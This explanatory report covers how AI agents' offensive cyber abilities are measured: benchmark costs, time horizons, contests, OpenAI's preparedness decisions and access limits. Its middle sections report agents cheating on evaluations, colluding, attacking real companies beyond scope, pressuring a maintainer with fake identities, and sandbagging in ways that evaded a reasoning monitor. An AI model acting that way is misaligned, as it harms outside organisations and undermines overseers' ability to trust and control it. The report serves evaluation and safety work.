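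Estimates of cost per success are also very uncertain when successes are rare. Irregular does not give the number of runs, but one success in 24 would produce a rate of about 4.16 per cent. The Wilson interval for that result would be 0.7 to 20 per cent, which would put the cost per success between about $200 and $5,400.

The token limit also affects the cost per success. If it is too low, the cost is spread over very few successes, and if it is too high, the evaluator pays for runs that continue long after they went wrong. AISI found the lowest cost per success between these extremes. Costs differ even more between models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that, for tasks that models solved reliably, AISI's costs ranged from about $15 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 to 28 cents for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

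### FrontierCyber

Milestones and known solution times are of little use when nobody knows in advance how to carry out the attack. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, introduced in June 2026, tests models on real phones, databases and other systems without planted vulnerabilities. Each challenge specifies the system, the security objective and the agent's starting conditions, and the agent has to work out the attack itself.

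Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it, based on factors such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the code, the agent's starting privileges and the number of flaws it will probably have to combine. Challenges fall into four bands: Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. After the runs, Irregular compares its predictions with the results.

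Besides the flag, which proves full success, evaluators can hide markers that show partial success. Irregular, for example, installs an app with a unique name on a phone. The phone's web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions. Such a marker can detect progress by a route nobody expected, because it shows what the agent reached regardless of how it got there.

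Experts review the partial solutions, with help from a scoring agent that Irregular calibrates against expert grades. They can therefore credit a real discovery that triggered no marker, but the score then depends partly on their judgement. Irregular warns elsewhere that deciding a run by expert judgement makes the raw results subjective. Its *Introducing SOLVE*, which presents a separate system for rating difficulty, likewise describes the ratings as a framework for judgement, not an objective score.

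Real systems change as their makers repair them, so Irregular evaluates models on dated snapshots that keep the challenges, software versions and scoring rules constant. To compare two models fairly, Irregular also requires them to run at the same time, because a vulnerability published between runs could make the same challenge easier for the later model, even on the same snapshot.

In Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot.

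| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The overall improvement is large, but the bands below Elite did not predict difficulty well. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on Easy challenges than on either. A claim that a model has "reached the Hard band" would therefore mean little without its results on the easier bands.

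Irregular also has a commercial interest in how these tests are perceived. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* names OpenAI and Anthropic as users of Irregular's evaluation suite, and Irregular worked with OpenAI to assess GPT-6 Astra. A company that sells evaluations benefits when older benchmarks look outdated, and it depends on good relations with the developers whose models it grades. Outsiders can't easily check the results because Irregular withholds details of vulnerabilities that may still affect real systems. The figures may still be right. The saturation of Cybench supports Irregular's case for harder tests, and a hidden flag leaves much less room for favouritism than a grade for partial progress.

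### Human time as a scale

Time horizons express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The research non-profit METR developed the method for software tasks, and *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) applied it to attacks. The evaluator assigns each task a human time, runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

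Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

where t is the human time, h is the time at which the model succeeds in half its attempts, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For h = 60 minutes and s = 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent on one-hour tasks and 20 per cent on four-hour tasks. Its 50 per cent horizon is then one hour and its 80 per cent horizon a quarter of that, so a horizon means nothing without the success rate it refers to.

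AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate, with up to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The tasks are self-contained puzzles in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, not whole networks.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which raises the yearly growth from a factor of 2.8 to 5.9. In its latest published update, from May 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done much better than either trend predicted, but it could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

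Leaving out any single earlier model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it does not depend on one result. The evidence is weaker for long tasks, because only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without failures on long tasks, almost any long horizon fits the data. The token limit makes the models fail more often, which keeps their horizons measurable but understates what they can do.

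Other researchers have found a similar pace. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, with ten security professionals. The study estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, and a 50 per cent horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. On a curve with s = 1, three hours corresponds to an 80 per cent horizon of 45 minutes, which is the figure to compare with Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes.

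### NeuroGrid and the teams behind the agents

Contests offer a more direct comparison with people. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* breaks down the results of NeuroGrid, the November 2025 contest, for the 958 human-only and 120 AI-assisted teams that attempted at least one challenge. The AI-assisted teams' advantage shrank steadily among stronger teams:

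| Teams compared | Ratio of solve rates, AI-assisted to human-only |
|---|---|
| All | 3.2 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 |

The best human-only team solved 36 challenges, the best AI-assisted team solved 32, and there were three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved. But among the top 5 per cent of teams, the AI-assisted ones solved challenges about four times as fast as the human-only ones, judging by the median times of teams that succeeded.

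The ratio of 3.2 partly reflects how Hack The Box calculated it, by averaging the ratios for individual challenges. This stops the most popular challenges from dominating, but it gives a lot of weight to challenges that very few human-only teams solved. If 4 per cent of AI-assisted teams and 0.5 per cent of human-only teams solve a challenge, its ratio is 8. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, the average solve rate was 27 per cent for AI-assisted teams and 16 per cent for human-only teams, a ratio of only 1.7.

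Even if the calculation were perfect, NeuroGrid would not be a test of autonomous agents. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, and those that had already built a working agent may have been more skilled or more committed than the average entrant. Of the active AI-assisted teams, 73 per cent solved something, compared with 46 per cent of the human-only teams. This gap could reflect that difference in skill or commitment, or a real benefit from AI, and the contest provides no way to separate the two.

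People on the AI-assisted teams could also choose a challenge, correct a mistake or stop the agent from wasting time. A solved challenge might therefore be almost entirely the agent's work or depend on one good human suggestion. Hack The Box sells training for both people and AI agents, and its report advises employers to invest in teams that combine the two. To measure an agent alone, an evaluator would have to run it on the same challenges without human help. To measure how much it helps people, the evaluator would have to choose at random which teams may use it.

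## When reaching the goal does not show the intended skill

A flag can mislead even when no person has helped the agent. The agent may have remembered the answer or found it online. The task may be broken, so that nobody can solve it or anybody can. The agent may have reached the flag by a shortcut that the designer overlooked, or it may have left the scope of the test. These failures distort scores in different ways, and evaluators need different evidence to detect them:

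| Failure | Usual effect on the score | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the training data or online | Too high | Lower success on new or rewritten tasks; records of web searches |
| Broken task | Too low if nobody can solve it, too high if it gives the answer away | A run of the known solution; odd success rates |
| Unintended shortcut | Too high | Comparison of the run with the designer's solution |
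| Action outside the scope | Too high if it yields the flag, otherwise unchanged or too low | Network records and live monitoring |

### Answers from memory or from the web

In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the results of a search for cheating in transcripts of CAISI's past tests. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, to solve the task in a way that makes the measurement invalid. Language models read the transcripts, which record what each agent wrote and did, and people then checked the cases of successful cheating.

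In at least 0.3 per cent of Cybench transcripts, the agent succeeded by looking up the answer. CAISI found three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for nine other models. The agents had searched the web for players' published solutions, and some retrieved the flag directly. Answers can also leak without the internet. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file they could access.

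Searching transcripts is unlikely to reveal that a model remembered an answer from training, because the agent doesn't need to look it up. Evaluators can check whether the success rate drops on challenges published after the training data ends, or on rewritten versions of the same challenges. In CAISI's analysis of guessing, every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, and no guess succeeded. If the models had memorised the flags, they should have guessed some correctly. The models could still have remembered the solution methods, which may help almost as much.

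### Broken tasks

A broken task usually lowers the score, because the agent fails at something that nobody could do. If a share b of the tasks is impossible, an agent that solves a share s of the whole set has solved

s / (1 − b)

of the tasks that can be solved. ExploitGym may contain many impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks before July 2026. Suppose all 198 were impossible, so that b = 0.22. If the 39.5 per cent that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5-Cyber covered the full set, the model would have solved about 51 per cent of the solvable tasks. Some of the 198 may only be very hard, in which case the correction is smaller. Nor does the record prove that the other 700 are solvable as intended, because OpenAI's grader accepted a correct flag without checking which flaw the agent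 had used.

If a challenge has a solution script, the evaluator can run it before each test. Otherwise, the evaluator has to rely on transcripts for evidence. AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts for problems such as refusals and faulty tool use, which can lower an agent's score even if it has the skill. A task that every model fails is also worth checking. Such checks can considerably change how a benchmark is interpreted, as Ding and Wu's audit of CyberGym did.

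An impossible task can also lead an agent to look for other ways to score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a challenge that a configuration mistake had made unsolvable. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, and the attempt set off a security alert. It did no damage and obtained no information, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

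### Shortcuts that count as solutions

CAISI found a much higher rate of false successes on its private version of CVE-Bench, at least 4.80 per cent of transcripts. Each task asks the agent to cause a specific effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive, by exploiting a known vulnerability. The checker tested only for the effect. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and GPT-4o, found ways to cause it without using the vulnerability, for example by overloading the server. Some of the 15 tasks had loopholes that several models found, which suggests a fault in those tasks.

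An evaluator who has identified false successes can count them as failures or discard the runs. If s is the observed success rate and x is the share of all runs that are false successes, the corrected rates are

s − x if they count as failures, and (s − x) / (1 − x) if the evaluator discards them.

If a model has an observed success rate of 30 per cent, and 4.8 percentage points of that are false successes, its corrected rate is 25.2 per cent when those runs count as failures and 26.5 per cent when they are discarded. CAISI suggests discarding such runs when they are rare and building automatic failures into the scoring when they are common. Neither correction shows whether the agent could have solved the task without the shortcut. To find out, the evaluator has to repair the task and run it again.

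### Why the scope has to settle the matter

A CTF partly tests whether the player can find unexpected routes, so an unintended solution may be the best evidence of skill in the whole test. Suppose an agent has to read a secret file on a server and finds a copy on a backup machine in the same range. If the written scope covers every machine in the range, the agent has solved the task, perhaps more cleverly than the designer did. If the scope covers only the server, the agent has broken the rules. If the scope is unclear about the backup machine, the evaluators have to decide whether the solution counts after they already know which model would benefit.

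CAISI's own rules had such gaps. According to *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI had never told agents not to look up Cybench flags, or that they had to use the specified vulnerability on CVE-Bench. Another rule was too strict because it limited agents to the information supplied, while CAISI thought it realistic for them to download the target's source code, as human researchers would. The new rules allow agents to inspect the code but not to look up analyses of the vulnerability. They also state that an agent fails if it causes the required effect without using the specified vulnerability.

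AISI says an agent cheats if it goes outside the scope or does something the rules prohibit in order to reach the goal by an unintended route, and it counts attempts whether or not they work. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates, over 475 runs per model, of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often.

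CAISI's 0.3 per cent counts only cheating that worked, so these rates are not comparable with it. They also don't mean that a tenth of AISI's reported successes are false, because AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published evaluations. It says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated the results. Manual review takes time and can still leave a result in doubt. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

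Asking an agent about its attempts is a poor substitute for reading the transcript. In AISI's experiments, models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time and often wrote no reasoning about them. Some models may have misunderstood the rules.

Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. CAISI's reviewing models flagged legitimate solutions as cheating, especially on CTF tasks, where designers hide flags in many ways. The models became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. However, a reviewer that flags every departure from the intended solution will also flag the most original solutions. CAISI used such overcautious review as a first filter and had people check what it flagged.

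### How agents left their tests in 2026

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results of METR's inquiry into the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which were attempting ExploitGym tasks with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

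In this incident, many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from the 198 that its models had never solved. Agents soon worked out how to obtain correct flags without exploiting their targets. However, they had read that the benchmark also checks how an agent obtained its flag, so they kept looking for a way to deceive that check. OpenAI's version did not include the check, so the agents could have scored on impossible tasks just by submitting the flags, and attacking Hugging Face brought them no higher score.

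According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. Both accounts may be partly right, since hundreds of agents took part. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 long transcripts to examine, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their conclusion about motives is therefore less certain than the evidence that the attack happened.

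OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations during CTF challenges. This happened in six of the 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. The challenges ran in environments that Irregular had built. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. In one challenge, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs.

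The first review missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic (2026) then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed these and found no further case of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had called them closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models' written reasoning treated the real systems as part of a simulation. By September, it considered that reasoning biased. Its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the target was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued its attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company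 but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued much less often. A written scope might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 case, but Mythos 5's behaviour is a reason not to rely on instructions alone.

Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that a model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. WUWM (2026) reports that Irregular said the incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's, but that Meta would not give further details. There may be other cases. According to CyberScoop, Irregular wrote of "a few interactions" in which models had acted in the real world, but The Record notes that Irregular did not give a total.

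AISI had switched internet access on deliberately. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges in July. In 10 of these runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

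In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within its scope, but agents also went outside the scope when the instructions were correct.

The 21 per cent for Mythos 5 is a poor estimate of how often it would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI's figures also can't be compared with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006. All of AISI's agents had open internet access and a hard range to solve, whereas Anthropic's total covers every run in which Anthropic thought access was possible.

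### What evaluators changed

Anthropic and AISI both stopped cyber evaluations while they investigated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new practices for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Cyber evaluations run without internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before each one.
- The model first tries to escape from the test environment under close human supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
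- The evaluator confirms that the challenge is solvable.
- The prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has configured the network wrongly, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that leaves the scope.

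AISI is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved the intended way. In July, its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic only after the agents had acted. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models in all evaluations that involve tools. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The company is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely.

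Monitors that read a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that examines transcripts after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably.

Anthropic has also tested models on a CTF deliberately designed to have no solution within its stated scope. The right response is to stop, which an ordinary flag checker would record as a failure. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about what these figures mean for real systems. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was.

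### Isolation and realism

Cutting off internet access prevents agents from looking up answers and protects outsiders, but it can also make a capable agent look weak by denying it the documentation and tools that human attackers get online. *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Irregular argues a full test of cyber capability requires internet access. Irregular sells such tests, but AISI gave much the same reason for leaving internet access on. CAISI also saw agents use the internet legitimately, mostly to install software packages.

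As a compromise, CAISI lets agents in its cyber tests install packages and visit a list of approved websites. This blocks most published solutions without taking away ordinary tools, but it doesn't guarantee containment. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, only a service for installing packages, and they got out by exploiting flaws in that service. It would be safer to copy the necessary packages and documents into the range before the run, though the designer would then have to predict what an agent might need.

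Realistic details in a range can also make it harder for an agent to recognise a real target. If a fictional company has convincing websites, accounts and documents, the agent may mistake a real company's systems for part of the range. Designers can reduce this risk without making the range less realistic, for example by checking that nobody outside it owns the fictional company's web address.

Switching off a model's safeguards involves a similar trade-off, because testers then learn little about how often a released product would attack outsiders. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

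An evaluator could test whether internet access is worth the risk by running the same model on the same range both offline and with a filtered, closely monitored connection. If the success rates are similar, the connection has added risk without improving the measurement. If they differ, the evaluator can check the transcripts to see whether the agent used the connection to get tools or answers. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy with the internet off, so an isolated range can still reveal strong abilities.

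## What decisions rest on these tests

AI developers use results from CTF tasks and ranges to decide who may use a model. Governments use them for security advice, and companies use them to choose agents for their own security teams. A flag has no use outside its test, so each decision also depends on assumptions about what the agent would do elsewhere.

### From a flag to a risk of harm

Getting from a solved scenario to a risk of harm takes a chain of four claims. Each needs evidence that the one before it does not supply:

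| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent solved the scenario | A correct flag, a transcript that shows how the agent obtained it, and repeated runs |
| It can attack similar networks | Success on new networks with other layouts and weaknesses, including some without a planted route |
| It can attack a defended organisation | Success while people monitor the network and respond to alarms |
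| It is likely to cause harm | Who can use the agent, what they want, whether its safeguards stop them, and how much damage a break-in does |

For the last claim, it also matters how often attackers try. The expected number of break-ins is

break-ins = attempts × chance of success per attempt

Suppose an agent succeeds against one defended company in 500. The agent is of little use to a spy with a single target, but a criminal who tries 10,000 companies can expect 20 break-ins. If each attempt costs $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, the criminal pays $1.68 million, or $84,000 per break-in. An agent with a low success rate can therefore still do a lot of harm if attackers can get access to it and earn more than they spend.

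### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) links test results to rules for developing and releasing a model. It concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds for cyber capability:

- **High:** the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It either automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.
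- **Critical:** the model, equipped with tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. Alternatively, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Both definitions concern well-protected targets, so capturing a flag on an undefended network can't show that a model meets either one. OpenAI therefore sets indicative thresholds, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, considers the scores alongside other evidence and can ask for deeper testing by experts. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects.

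The company that sells the model also sets the thresholds and makes the decision, although it uses outside evaluators such as Irregular. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

### The February decision on GPT-5.3-Codex

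OpenAI's models improved on CTF challenges from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The company then began planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk.

In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that past cyber incidents with severe harm had all required three skills, and that the company used one test for each:

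| Skill | Test | What counts | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional CTF challenges | At least one success in 12 attempts | About the same | About the same |
| Consistency | 34 web applications from CVE-Bench | Average success of single attempts | 87% | 90% |
| Carrying out a whole attack | 15 emulated networks | At least one success in 16 attempts | 53% | 80% |

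The only clear improvement is in the number of networks solved, which rose from 8 to 12. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency required for High, but the 3-point gap on CVE-Bench amounts to about three of the 102 runs and could easily be chance.

The rule for the networks is also a poor measure of reliability. With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds only 4.2 per cent of the time has an even chance of passing a network. This leniency is appropriate for a test meant to detect danger.

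One of the three unsolved networks tests whether the agent can avoid detection, and temporarily locks it out if it triggers too many defences. GPT-5.3-Codex first solved it by finding a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log and using the key to delete the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed. Counting the original success would have raised its score to 13 networks out of 15, or 87 per cent. The repaired network is a better test of stealth, but the original success is still relevant to real attacks because companies also leave keys in logs.

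OpenAI describes success on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High capability. CTF challenges have scripted attack paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the test networks lack both strong defences and the clutter of a network in daily use. The company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability, but could not rule it out. Irregular's results did not strengthen the evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench and succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts at Irregular's network attack challenges, compared with 100 per cent for the older GPT-5.2-thinking, which ran in different software.

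The designation was still a reasonable precaution. If it was wrong, some legitimate users faced unnecessary checks, but wrongly withholding it would have given attackers a dangerous tool with weaker safeguards.

### The September decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September, less than four weeks later, and released it on 3 September.

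By then, OpenAI had retired its CTF set and CVE-Bench because recent models scored too close to the maximum. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the same problem with Cybench. A saturated set can still serve as a minimum requirement, because a model that fails it is unlikely to pass harder tests, but it can't distinguish High capability from Critical.

The replacements mostly test attacks on real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one new set of 22 targets modelled on software in the company's own systems. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra broke into 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. The card also gives a reason to discount Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

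OpenAI's experts ran the tests that came closest to the definition of Critical. They gave Astra a goal, source code, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

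Even so, one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular tested without internet access, while OpenAI's experts allowed it, and the two may define "hardened" differently. OpenAI is withholding the product names and configurations to protect users, so outsiders can't settle the question. The designation therefore rests partly on expert judgement, as the framework allows.

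None of the automated tests in the card uses a whole company network. Critical requires meeting only one of its two conditions, so OpenAI could base its decision on attacks against single programs. The Zero Energy result came three months later and did not affect the decision.

Under the framework's 2025 text, OpenAI must also halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls. The clause allows this because OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate and when it has specified them.

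### Who may use the model

Access limits act on the last claim in the chain. They leave the model's ability unchanged but make it harder for attackers to use.

After the High designation, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* adds that automatic monitors redirected high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. Customers who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

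The limits on Astra are stricter. OpenAI at first gave access for advanced security work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to more defenders through a level called Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI, Astra completes 2.4 per cent of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. For authorised practice attacks, the figures are 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. A defender may need a proof-of-concept exploit to show that a flaw is serious, so ordinary access also blocks useful work.

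OpenAI tests a model's safeguards separately from its capability. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker may try many times, so OpenAI also monitors conversations and can restrict or ban accounts.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence of safety

An evaluator tests a model with a limited number of attempts and a particular scaffold, but an attacker may make more attempts and use a better scaffold. If a model fails all 16 attempts on a network, its true success rate could still be as high as 19 per cent (the upper limit of the 95 per cent Wilson interval). Incalmo's effect on older models shows how much a scaffold can improve performance. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

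A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the answers Astra got wrong on purpose. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows only that it can sandbag, not that it tends to.

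Failures are still useful for comparing models. On Zero Energy, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly weaker than the Astra models. But this doesn't show that Sol is safe. A developer who wants to claim safety has to try hard to make the model succeed by switching off refusals, using the best available scaffold, and raising the budget until further increases stop helping. The developer also has to report these conditions with the result.

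Such a claim also becomes outdated quickly when it concerns AI models in general. GPT-5.3-Codex solved no CyScenarioBench challenges in February 2026. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 6 of the 10 challenges at least once, and Astra had solved 9.

### Why a success can overstate the risk

In most ranges, an agent can set off alarms for hours and still win. Irregular's separate tests of evasion suggest that models have improved less at staying unnoticed than at attacking. Irregular reports that in its September assessment, Astra succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts at evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51 per cent. On vulnerability research and exploitation, Astra scored 100 per cent and Sol 85 per cent. Astra's higher score on exploitation may hardly improve the chance of success in an attack that depends on staying hidden.

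An evaluator could measure the effect of a security team by running the same agent on the same range with and without one. If the agent succeeded in 12 of 12 runs without the team and 3 of 12 with it, the lower figure would be the better guide to how the agent would perform against a company with a similar team.

A success in a test without defenders can still be relevant to real organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which shows that agents can sometimes get into a working company's systems. The absence of defenders also matters much less for the many organisations that are less secure than a hardened range.

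A failed test may underestimate what a model can do, while a success in a test without defenders may overestimate what the same model would achieve against a particular company. A developer deciding on safeguards should give more weight to the possible underestimate, because withdrawing a released model does not undo the attacks it has already helped with. An insurer estimating the losses of well-defended clients needs to correct for the possible overestimate.

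### Official advice and testing standards

Britain's NCSC treated the Zero Energy result as a reason to act, despite its limits as evidence. The NCSC's Peter Haigh wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks on their own, as Help Net Security reports. He advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. The NCSC's other advice includes these measures:

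- Reduce the number of systems that people can reach from the internet, and keep a record of who owns each one.
- Install security updates within hours.
- Replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor.
- Use passkeys where possible, protect administrators' accounts and keep tested backups.
- Monitor continuously for intruders, and plan how to isolate affected systems and recover.

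The range result supports some of this advice better than the rest. The router mistake let the agents reach protected services from the start, so the runs didn't test how much it helps to hide systems from the internet. They also didn't test monitoring by people. But these measures also protect against human attackers, so organisations would benefit from them even if the result exaggerated the danger from AI. Recommending them therefore requires less evidence than banning a model would.

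Haigh also expects open models, which anyone can download and run, to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. He cites AISI's finding that open models lag the leading models by four to six months. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, that would mean January to March 2027. A developer can't withdraw an open model or monitor everyone who runs it, so access limits like OpenAI's mainly give defenders time to prepare.

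Ranges can also inform advice on using AI for defence. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* followed research on how well agents carry out realistic attacks. It introduced joint work with the NCSC on how defenders could use AI, for example to harden their systems.

Constantin reported in July that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most capable models. Secrecy would help keep the tasks out of training data, but it would also prevent outside researchers from checking for broken tasks or unintended shortcuts.

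### Appraising an agent for a job

A company that wants an agent on its security team risks more by relying on an ability the agent lacks than by overlooking one it has. The reverse is true for a developer testing a model for dangerous abilities.

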